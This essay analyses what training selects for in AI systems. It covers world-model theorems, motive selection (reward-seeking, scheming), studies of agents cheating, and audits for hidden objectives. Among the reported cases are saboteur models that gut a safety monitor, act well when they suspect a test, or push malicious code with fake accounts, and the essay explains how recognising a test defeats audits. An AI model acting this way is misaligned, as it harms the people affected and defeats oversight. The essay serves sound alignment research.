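The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. At least two actions are available, and each leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. Every state can be reached from every other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a door and then opening it, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is its maximum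 failure rate compared with a perfect agent.

The proof works by giving the agent choices that reveal what it knows. Imagine a door that opens with some unknown probability p when the agent pushes it. We offer the agent two ways to succeed. It can press a left-hand button and then see the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a right-hand button and see it open more than k times. A good agent presses the button for whichever result is more likely. We repeat the question with different values of k. If the agent switches from right to left at about k = 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. The same method gives an estimate for every action in every state, with an error of at most

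√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a door that opens 70% of the time, this gives the following limits in percentage points.

| Failure rate (δ) | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 65 | 6.5 |

An agent that does only a hundredth as well as a perfect one, but keeps that up on very deep goals, must still have a quite accurate model of the door's behaviour. Designs without such a model can't pass a test of this kind, however many there are. Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption.

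The theorem allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If the door opens only once in 1,000 pushes, an agent with a 10% failure rate and goals up to depth 101 can misjudge that probability by nearly half a percentage point, almost five times its true value. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible, so the theorem gives little assurance that a capable system understands unlikely disasters.

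An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not have a recoverable world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent performs perfectly, its choices give no useful information about how likely each action is to work. To choose the better of two actions, the agent needs to know only which is more likely to work, not how likely either is. A developer who scores single steps therefore can't use the theorem to infer that the agent has such a model, even if every step is perfect.

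Real agents often act partly at random and can't see everything around them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, though with a weaker guarantee, even though randomness sometimes lets a program succeed with less understanding, as in some fast tests for prime numbers. For the 70% door, a 10% failure rate and goals of depth 101, the error limit for a random agent in a fully visible environment is about 11 percentage points instead of 7.

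The extension also requires a failure rate below 50%, because an agent could meet a looser limit without knowing how often the door opens. If it chose a button by tossing a coin and then carried out its choice perfectly, it would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance of success. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering only two alternative sequences are enough to recover a model, so the agent doesn't have to be as general as the original theorem assumed.

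Neither theorem restricts an agent's goals. In both, the agent is given goals from outside and has to be good at achieving all of them. For example, an agent that understands how doors work can use that knowledge to let people out or to lock them in.

### Same behaviour, different machinery

The word "contain" in these titles also needs careful reading. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can question the agent can reconstruct a model of its environment. They don't prove that the agent stores the model in a separate part, or that it consults a model when it plans. Theorems about expected utility have the same limit, because they describe an agent's choices and not how it makes them.

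Two chess programs could play identical moves in every position, one by searching ahead and the other by looking up each move in a gigantic table. No test of their moves could distinguish them, so the filter strength between them is exactly 1. In practice the table isn't a candidate, because chess has more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible positions and no computer could store a move for each. We can therefore use limits on memory to infer something about a program's structure that we couldn't infer from its behaviour.

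In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth considers the researcher Scott Garrabrant's question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Wentworth expects that it does for agents that evolve on a large scale in complex environments. One reason is that a decision fixed during training has to suit every environment the system might meet, whereas a decision made later can use what the system has observed. The more environments vary, the more a system gains by planning as it goes.

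Wentworth also expects selection to favour modular systems, whose parts work fairly independently. In simulations, evolution produced modular systems when the goals varied in a modular way, though Wentworth knew of no general theorem to explain this. Another argument is that selection has trouble finding a good design if every small change ruins it. In a modular system, many changes affect only the inside of one part, so there should be many good designs close together.

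Wentworth supports the case for modularity with a calculation about two adjustable numbers, x and y, but the calculation seems to count against it. If the loss in performance is x<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup>, the numbers affect it independently. If the loss is x<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup> + 1.9xy, they interact strongly, and raising one can almost make up for lowering the other. The set of values with a loss below any given limit is then about three times as large. Strong interaction can therefore make good designs easier to find, so the case for modularity has to rest on the other arguments.

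Even a proof that successful AI systems have separate goals and plans would not show what those goals are. If an honest model and a scheming model score equally well, one can be a more likely result than the other only if training produces its motive more easily.

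## Which motives does training favour?

Training can also favour one motive over another if the two lead to different behaviour on some tasks, such as those that reward cheating. Alex Mallen's essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which develops a diagram by Buck Shlegeris, considers both this and how easily each motive arises. In its model, a motive gains influence over an AI system to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the motive selected. The result also depends on a prior over motives, which covers everything else that makes training more likely to produce some motives than others.

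### From an action to influence

Mallen starts with "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI system that affect what it does. A robot might have one that makes it reach for rubbish whenever rubbish appears near the centre of its camera view. If picking up rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the parts of the network that led to that action, so the pattern gains influence.

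A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the system expects to lead to some result X. "The AI wants X" is shorthand for this, and doesn't imply a long-term plan or a separate part of the network that stores X. Even a tendency to close every bracket in code counts as a motive. One network can have many motives at once.

Mallen's main example is a coding agent whose reward for each task is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. The diagram is a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Its main line is:

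actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after release → long-term power → paperclips

To estimate how strongly training favours a motive, we find its target on the graph and ask whether an agent that pursued this target competently would also gain influence after release. It would if the target causes that influence, as reward does. It would also do so if the target is an effect of influence that the agent can't easily bring about in any other way. Paperclips in the distant future, which stand for any long-term goal, might be such a target.

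The answer is less clear if the target is neither a cause nor an effect of influence, because how strongly training favours the motive can then depend on what the agent can do. Suppose the agent wants a high number in the log file where the developer records rewards. If it can edit the file, it can get what it wants without earning any reward, and training won't strengthen the motive. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, and the motive gains influence.

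### Three kinds of motive that score well

A fitness-seeker wants influence after release, or something that directly causes it, for its own sake. The simplest kind is a reward-seeker. In the coding example, all influence comes through reward, so no motive can do better than one that maximises reward. An influence-seeker behaves differently from a reward-seeker when reward and influence conflict. If developers test an agent by offering a high reward for something harmful, a reward-seeker accepts even if it knows that they will then try to train the habit away. An influence-seeker refuses in order to avoid exposure.

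A schemer wants influence only as a means to a later goal, such as making paperclips. Mallen points out that it may sometimes serve that goal better by copying its weights to an outside computer, offering its developers a deal or deliberately doing poor safety research, all of which put its release at risk. It may also mistake a trap for a real opportunity. Schemers may therefore score somewhat worse than fitness-seekers.

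A schemer also does not need to pursue the same goal everywhere. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, rarely schemed overall, but it did so to protect values about animal welfare in some situations and values about avoiding harm in others.

Mallen calls the remaining kind a "kludge", a mixture of narrow drives that together earn a high reward. A coding agent might have one drive to pass sensible tests, another to write special code to pass faulty ones, and a third to flatter the reward model. Each drive has to earn reward only in the situations where it is active. Anthropic researchers have produced a model that cheats on coding tasks but behaves well in conversation.

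Narrow drives are less useful on new kinds of task. If the agent can tell what would score well but has no drive to do it, training strengthens whatever general motive gets it to act on that knowledge. Language models similarly learn general patterns of text because these help in more places than a memorised passage does. This argument is weaker if training has little variety, because an agent trained on only a handful of reward functions might develop a separate drive for each.

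In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stresses that the best-scoring versions of all three kinds behave the same way in training, at least if there is a single best way to behave. They differ after release. A schemer might disable oversight or influence the goals of future models. A fitness-seeker would probably keep following local incentives, which Mallen thinks makes it easier to control, though not safe. Some models with mixed drives would behave much as they did in training, while others might try to take over.

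The same cheating can therefore be a sign of very different dangers. A competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as its abilities grew, while a system with a few habits that suited its training tasks would be unlikely to pursue them.

One reader objected that any of the three kinds could turn out well or badly, so the classification doesn't reveal much about how well a model is aligned. Mallen accepted the first point as technically true but thought schemers far more dangerous than fitness-seekers, because fitness-seekers' unwanted preferences are probably more limited in scope and time.

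### How a flawed reward penalises obedience

Developers usually want a model that follows instructions. Training would favour this motive as strongly as any other if following instructions always earned the highest reward, but in practice it sometimes earns less. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 coding tasks have a faulty test that rejects correct code. An agent that follows instructions writes correct code and fails those 50 tests, while a reward-seeker, a schemer or an agent with a suitable mixture of drives writes code that passes them.

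Whenever cheating succeeds on one of the 50 faulty tasks, training strengthens it. Honest and cheating agents behave the same way on the other 950 tasks, so training on those tasks does not favour the honest agent or offset the seemingly small 5% difference in score.

But training can reward cheating only if the agent tries it. Mallen thinks many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Their behaviour then stays closer to that of the pretrained model.

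Developers can repair the tests, or they can change the instructions to match the reward, a method known as inoculation prompting. If the instructions say that passing the tests is all that matters on this task, an agent that writes special code for a faulty test is still following instructions. An agent that mostly follows instructions could also avoid losing reward through a narrow habit of satisfying faulty tests.

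Another approach is to score the steps of an agent's work instead of the outcome, so that training less strongly favours a drive to reach outcomes by any means. Mallen argues that training would still favour schemers just as strongly, because a schemer will produce whatever steps earn the reward.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are invented. The selection weights are relative, so a motive with a weight of 3 is three times as likely to come through training as one with a weight of 1. The table uses the simplifying assumption that one motive ends up in control, so it leaves out mixtures of drives.

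| Motive | Prior | Selection weight | Prior × weight | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 60% | 1 | 60 | 32% |
| Fitness-seeking | 10% | 4 | 40 | 21% |
| Scheming, for any goal | 30% | 3 | 90 | 47% |

Fitness-seeking has the highest selection weight but is the least likely result, because it starts with the smallest share. Scheming overtakes instruction-following at a filter strength of only 3, or about 1.6 bits.

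The result depends heavily on the prior for schemers. If it were 3% instead of 30%, with the difference going to instruction-following, the probabilities after training would be 64% for instruction-following, 29% for fitness-seeking and 7% for scheming. So people who agree about what the reward favours can make opposite forecasts because their priors differ.

More selection makes the prior matter less. If the original filter acted twice, with independent effects, the probabilities would be 12%, 33% and 55%. If it acted four times, they would be 1%, 51% and 48%, making fitness-seeking the most likely. Mallen doesn't expect developers to optimise even dangerously capable systems so hard that only the best-scoring motives remain, so the prior should still matter.

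### What sets the prior?

Simplicity may be one reason training favours a motive. A general motive such as "get reward" or "make paperclips" can guide an agent in every situation, so it may take fewer weights to represent than a long list of narrow drives. This favours both fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures of such drives. Schemers may have a further advantage, since training could produce whichever long-term goal is simplest. There are also many possible long-term goals, which may raise schemers' combined share, but only to the extent that training tends to produce those goals.

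These arguments are usually about the simplicity of the goal alone, but training shapes the whole network. Belrose and Pope's doubts about a separate "goal slot" also apply here, because without such a slot, a goal that is shorter to describe need not make the network simpler. The network also has to compute when cheating or good behaviour would serve the goal, and the machinery for this could take up more space than a simple goal saves.

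Speed is a reason to expect fewer schemers. A schemer has to work out that a high score will help it achieve a long-term goal, such as making paperclips, while a reward-seeker can skip that step. A model with a narrow drive is faster still. But a schemer could rely on quick habits for most of its work and reason about its long-term goal only occasionally, so it would be only slightly slower.

Another reader asked whether speed belongs in the prior, since slowness should matter only if it lowers the reward. Mallen agreed that an explicit penalty for long answers is part of selection. But a transformer can do only a limited number of sequential computations for each token, and gradient descent may favour using fewer of them even when the reward doesn't.

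In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith suspects that a schemer loses more from the time its extra reasoning takes than it gains from having a simpler goal, though both effects may be small. A model that understands its training already has a concept of reward, so aiming at reward should take up little more space than aiming at something simpler.

The order in which motives form can also matter. If developers catch and penalise a particular way of cheating early in training, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have earned more. Motives can also change after they form. If a schemer never needs to do anything in training except earn reward, its long-term goal may fade from disuse and leave a reward-seeker. Mallen thinks the behavioral selection model won't help much in predicting the result if each change to the network depends heavily on the motives it already has.

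Reinforcement learning usually begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to imitate many kinds of writer and character. Anthropic compares language models to actors or authors who can simulate a vast range of characters, including the AI assistant. If that is right, the motives a model is likely to have when reinforcement learning starts depend partly on how the training text portrays AI assistants. Developers can change this text, so researchers can test its effect.

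### Changing the prior with one per cent of the text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each version on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on about 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. One version used the ordinary text, and another used text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI. The other two used the ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

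The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do in a given situation. Each question offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving evaluators. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to check whether the effect would carry over to them.

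| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% shows little preference either way. The documents about well-behaved AI changed the odds of an acceptable choice from 55:45 to 91:9, a factor of about eight, or three bits. The effect was at least as large on the questions without matching documents, so the model hadn't merely learned the answers to particular questions.

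Much of this effect remained after all four models went through the same further training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse responses. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. This improvement came with a drop of two to four percentage points in average scores on tests of general ability.

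Adding examples of badly behaved AI had a less predictable effect. After further training, the model that had read them throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added similar documents only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. Adding a tenth as many good examples at the very end worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with 15% misaligned choices after further training instead of 13%.

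In the experiment, models with the same architecture made very different choices after a small change in their training text, which shows that architecture and the number of possible goals don't alone determine the base rate of good behaviour. But the experiment measured only choices, and a capable schemer would also choose the acceptable action. It also had only one training run for each version and no reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, where a flawed reward would favour cheating. A prior that survives further training on conversations may not survive such reinforcement learning.

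### How often do released models cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security start-up launched in December 2026, provides evidence about models that have been through such training. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

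The cheating rates for the 20 models range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the odds of cheating differ by a factor of about 200. Models from the same company also vary widely. Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Modern training therefore doesn't produce a single rate of cheating. The low rates show that developers can build a capable agent that seldom cheats on these tasks, but some models that cheat often have still reached customers. The tracker doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the prior and how much from selection, because the models differ in their pretraining text, rewards and later safety training all at once. It would be more informative to compare versions of one model that differ only in how many faulty tests they encountered in training.

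The rates also don't show which motives a model has. A model that follows instructions should rarely cheat, and the same is true of an influence-seeker or a schemer that recognises the test. A high rate is some evidence against such a skilled schemer, since cheating openly would risk exposure, but it is consistent with either a reward-seeker or a model with a mixture of bad habits. Some cheating may also go undetected, so UK AISI, which used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, treats its results as lower bounds.

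### Models that reason about their own training

An agent's written reasoning sometimes provides more direct evidence of its motives. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report on transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might use its output for training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to prompt such reasoning.

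A schemer needs this ability, because it can't protect its goals from training without considering how its behaviour will affect its training. But GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. So the finding shows that a current model can take one of the steps in scheming without prompting, but not how common schemers are.

Højmark and Newman think the reasoning probably developed during reinforcement learning, from reward-seeking and from elaborate reasoning about how developers would score the task. If so, selection for one kind of motive can build abilities that another kind depends on, and a model that starts as a fitness-seeker may be closer to becoming a schemer than its behaviour suggests. Testing this would require transcripts from throughout training, not only from the finished model.

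OpenAI found similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes considered the risk and went ahead anyway. In some cases it asked for its output to be left out of training or to receive a negative reward. A simple reward-seeker would have no reason to ask for a negative reward, so the model can't have been one in those cases.

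Reasoning of this kind could eventually change an AI system's motives in ways that the behavioral selection model leaves out. Mallen later wrote that reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of AI motives, and expects culture to matter too, as it does for people. For example, if many copies of an AI system can read and add to a shared memory, an idea that one copy writes there can change how the others behave without further training. If a system keeps learning while in use, a forecast of its motives also has to specify a date.

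## Can developers test their way to the property they want?

A developer who can't predict a model's motives from its training can still test the finished model. The test's value depends on what the developer does with a model that fails. If the developer discards it and trains another, the odds rule gives the chance that the first model to pass is a good one. If the developer keeps training the same model until it passes, passing may be almost no evidence that the model is good.

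### One test, used in two ways

Matt MacDermott's 2025 example illustrates the difference. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model. Most of the ideas are bad, so a model trained with a randomly chosen idea has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails can produce a misaligned model that passes.

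Suppose the developer runs the test only at the end of training. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. So do 9 of the 90 misaligned models. If the developer throws away every model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, getting one that passes takes between five and six attempts on average.

Now suppose the developer makes the test part of training and penalises the model for failing it. Gradient descent will tend towards a small change that avoids the penalty, and in a misaligned model the smallest such change hides the misalignment without removing it. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is probably still about 10%. Unlike the 50% figure, which follows from the assumptions, this estimate is a judgement about how gradient descent would behave.

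MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give £1 million to someone who speaks French. Both will accept anyone who can translate "I want a million pounds". One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate it, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the question and the prize, and the next passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT and collects the money.

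The test has a filter strength of 9 only for models that have never trained on it. The measured pass rates still apply when a developer discards models that fail, because discarding some models doesn't change the others. Training on the test does change the models. If it raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to nearly 100%, the filter strength falls to about 1, and the probability that a passing model is aligned is close to the base rate.

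### How many models can a developer throw away?

Even when the developer only discards failures, the result depends on the base rate and the quality of the tests. The table varies both. The weak test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones.

| Aligned before testing | Test | Aligned among models that pass | Average training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The original test | 50% | 5.6 |
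| 10% | Two such tests, independent | 90% | 11 |
| 1% | The original test | 8% | 9.3 |
| 1% | Two such tests, independent | 45% | 56 |
| 1% | The weak test | 2% | 2.2 |

A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, which it won't be if the same misaligned models tend to pass both. It also requires more training runs, about twice as many with a base rate of 10% and six times as many with a base rate of 1%. With the 1% base rate, a model that passes two good tests is still slightly more likely to be misaligned than aligned, and the developer has to train an average of 56 models to find one that passes both. The weak test requires few training runs but barely improves the odds that the chosen model is aligned.

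A company is unlikely to discard dozens of leading models. Suppose it can make only three attempts. Under the original example's assumptions, there is a 55% chance that all three models fail the test. If the company then releases the last one anyway, that model has about a 1% chance of being aligned. The overall chance of releasing an aligned model is 23%, less than half of what it seemed to be in the original example.

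### When training ideas fail together

The example also assumes that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. One objection is that real ideas probably succeed or fail together, because the same community of researchers came up with them and most will be applied to the same kind of network and much the same text. Many of the ideas may work if alignment is easy, and perhaps none will if it is hard.

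In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who retrains until a model passes will end up with a passing model either way, so the chance that it is aligned is 10%, the same as with no test.

The number of failures before a model passes is still informative. A model that passes at the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. If one model failed before it, the chance is 10%, and if two did, it is about 1%. The developer should therefore count the discarded models as evidence about the one it keeps.

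MacDermott accepted that retraining helps only if some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that no idea works, and otherwise one idea in five does. The average chance that an idea works is still 10%, but retraining until a model passes the test now gives a 35% chance of alignment. That is well short of 50%, but much better than the 10% chance without a test.

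If some ideas are better than others, a developer can also use the test to find out which. The developer can train several small models with each idea and drop the ideas whose models keep failing, which should work better than picking an idea at random each time. The developer is then using test results to decide how to train, so the test is no longer entirely separate from training.

### Is there a line between training and testing?

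A published reply to MacDermott argued that training and testing for alignment can't be sharply separated, because almost anything a developer rewards has some correlation with alignment, and the pretraining text may already contain the test questions or something like them. Since the developer can't keep every sign of alignment out of training, they have to choose which ones to hold back.

The odds rule applies to either choice:

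odds after testing = odds of alignment under this training × filter strength under this training

Holding the test back gives odds of alignment of 1/9 × 9, or even odds. Suppose training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 40% and cut the filter strength from 9 to 2. The odds would then be 2/3 × 2, a 57% chance of alignment, so training on the test would be slightly better. If the filter strength fell to 1, the chance would be 40%, which is worse than holding the test back but better than the 23% chance for the developer limited to three runs.

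MacDermott's figure of 10% therefore depends on the assumption that training on the test never makes a model more aligned. That assumption is plausible for a finished model that is one small change away from passing the test without being aligned. It is less plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to do this and its values may still be easy to change. Tice and colleagues' experiment with stories of well-behaved AI is some evidence that developers can raise the base rate. But adding the stories at the end of pretraining worked almost as well, so the experiment is only weak evidence that early training is special.

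Training on a bad test can also lower the base rate. Suppose the test penalises a model for admitting mistakes. A mostly aligned model with a few small faults would struggle to pass while staying honest, whereas a dishonest model could avoid the penalty by admitting nothing.

Developers can end up training on a test without adding it to the reward, because they often revise a model that fails instead of discarding it. Suppose the developer in the example revises every failed model until it passes. All 100 models then pass, and 10 of them were aligned from the start. For half of the 100 to end up aligned, the revisions would have to fix 40 of the 81 misaligned models that failed at first, not just hide their flaws. If the revisions fixed one in five, only 26 of the 100 would be aligned.

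This kind of drift is usually slower than training on the test directly. People who build image classifiers, for example, hold back some pictures as a validation set and use the scores on it to decide what to try next. They can overfit to those pictures, but in practice this is a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data. One reason is that a pass or a fail gives the developer at most one bit of information, while gradient descent gets a direction for every weight at every step. A developer who reads long transcripts of each failure learns much more, and can aim the next revision at the test more accurately. That is a reason to keep at least one test that nobody looks at until the revisions are over.

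### Planting faults to measure a test

All these calculations use pass rates that MacDermott made up. To measure real ones, researchers can plant a known fault in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and see whether they find it. The researchers also need to include models without the fault, because a test that fails every model catches every fault but has a filter strength of 1 at best.

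Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early exercise of this kind. The company trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, which was to exploit flaws in how the model was scored.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues measured both halves of filter strength, which are catching saboteurs and clearing benign models. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work and trained three copies to sabotage that work. One saboteur, asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of warning signs. An automated auditor tested the three saboteurs and two benign models, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's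 real audits had two hours to review the results. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its overall report and average scores obscured that evidence because they also covered thousands of other transcripts, many showing milder misbehaviour. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The company's production model misbehaved much less than any of the five, and with so little other misbehaviour to obscure sabotage, the automated auditor would have been enough.

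Five models are too few to estimate the filter strength precisely. An audit that catches only half of such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. If good models always pass, catching half of the bad ones gives a filter strength of 2, catching 90% gives 10, and catching 99% gives 100. Filter strength therefore depends on how rarely the audit misses a bad model, and low miss rates are the hardest to measure. To be reasonably confident of a 99% catch rate, a developer would need to plant about 300 faults and catch them all.

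*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used more models and harder ones. The researchers built 56, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

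The table converts some of the results into filter strengths, on the generous assumption that no good model would fail. The last column applies these strengths to a developer that produces an aligned model 10% of the time.

| Audit | Behaviours found | Filter strength | Aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 2.4 | 21% |
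| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 7.5 | 45% |
| Average tool, hardest models | 22.2% | 1.3 | 12% |

The best tool had another AI model write many different openings for the audited model to continue. It worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. On these, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A catch rate measured on faults planted one way may therefore be a poor guide to faults planted another way, and nobody knows which way produces faults most like those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think that planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, because the training that plants them changes only a small part of the model.

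The conversion is rough in other ways. *AuditBench* has no clean models, so we don't know how often the agent would have wrongly accused one. On the other hand, a real auditor might block a suspicious model without being able to name its fault.

A tool that finds fewer behaviours can still be a useful second check. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found slightly fewer behaviours overall than with ordinary chat (30.9% against 35.5%). But it noticed excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. It found a planted concern for animal welfare more often with ordinary chat, in 60 of 64 runs compared with 37 with Petri. An audit that used both tools would miss fewer behaviours than one that used either twice.

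Outside reviewers have begun to ask about catch rates too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity, or catch rate, of the company's alignment assessment. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR also thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results.

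### When models recognise the test

A test can fail as a filter if models recognise it, even if they were never trained on it. Suppose, in MacDermott's example, that a misaligned model always passes when it recognises the test, and otherwise passes 10% of the time as before.

| Misaligned models that recognise the test | Their pass rate | Filter strength | Aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
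| None | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| A quarter | 33% | 2.8 | 24% |
| Half | 55% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Nine in ten | 91% | 1 | 10% |

The test loses more than two-thirds of its strength if only a quarter of the misaligned models recognise it, because the ones that then pass far outnumber the few that would have passed anyway.

One of Anthropic's planted saboteurs behaved this way, although nobody had trained it to. When an employee demanded that it release another AI model without authorisation, it wondered whether the request was a test, reasoned that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for real sabotage later, and refused. It would have passed a test that scored only its actions. The auditor could identify it as a saboteur because its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging the company.

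An aligned model may notice that it is in a test and behave just as it would have anyway, so noticing the test isn't in itself evidence of misalignment. But we would expect both aligned and misaligned models to behave well in a test they recognise, so good behaviour there hardly changes the odds that the model is aligned.

The UK AI Security Institute encountered this problem in October 2026 while investigating an accident in its own testing. In July, Claude Mythos 5 had worked on a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

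In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) first replayed that case in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this information, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm someone real. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 pieces, so a test that only asked questions would have missed its worst behaviour.

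They then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The newer Claude models tried much less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of the runs checked for this.

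Either better alignment or better recognition of tests would explain the fall in attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently attribute the fall to alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation. The models' stated reasons are weak evidence for better alignment. When they held back, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. But a model that had recognised the test might well give the same reasons as the first three.

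A rough calculation shows how much a model's recognition of the test can weaken the evidence. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs. If we treat the runs as independent and ignore recognition, a true attack rate above 1% is unlikely. But suppose, using an invented figure, that the model recognised the test in 270 of the runs and we learned nothing from those. The remaining 30 clean runs would be compatible with an attack rate of almost 10% when the model doesn't suspect a test. The newer models may be as well behaved as they look, but the test provides much weaker evidence of it than 300 runs would suggest.

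Suspicion can also distort results in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack them when it would have left real people alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it said the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attack rate might be lower in a real exercise. The institute still advises evaluators to take such attacks seriously, since Mythos 5 had wrongly described its real victim as simulated.

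If developers discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, the remaining runs may still include some in which it suspected one without writing that down. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, though both could tell tests from real use. The remaining runs may also differ from the discarded ones in other ways, such as offering fewer tempting opportunities.

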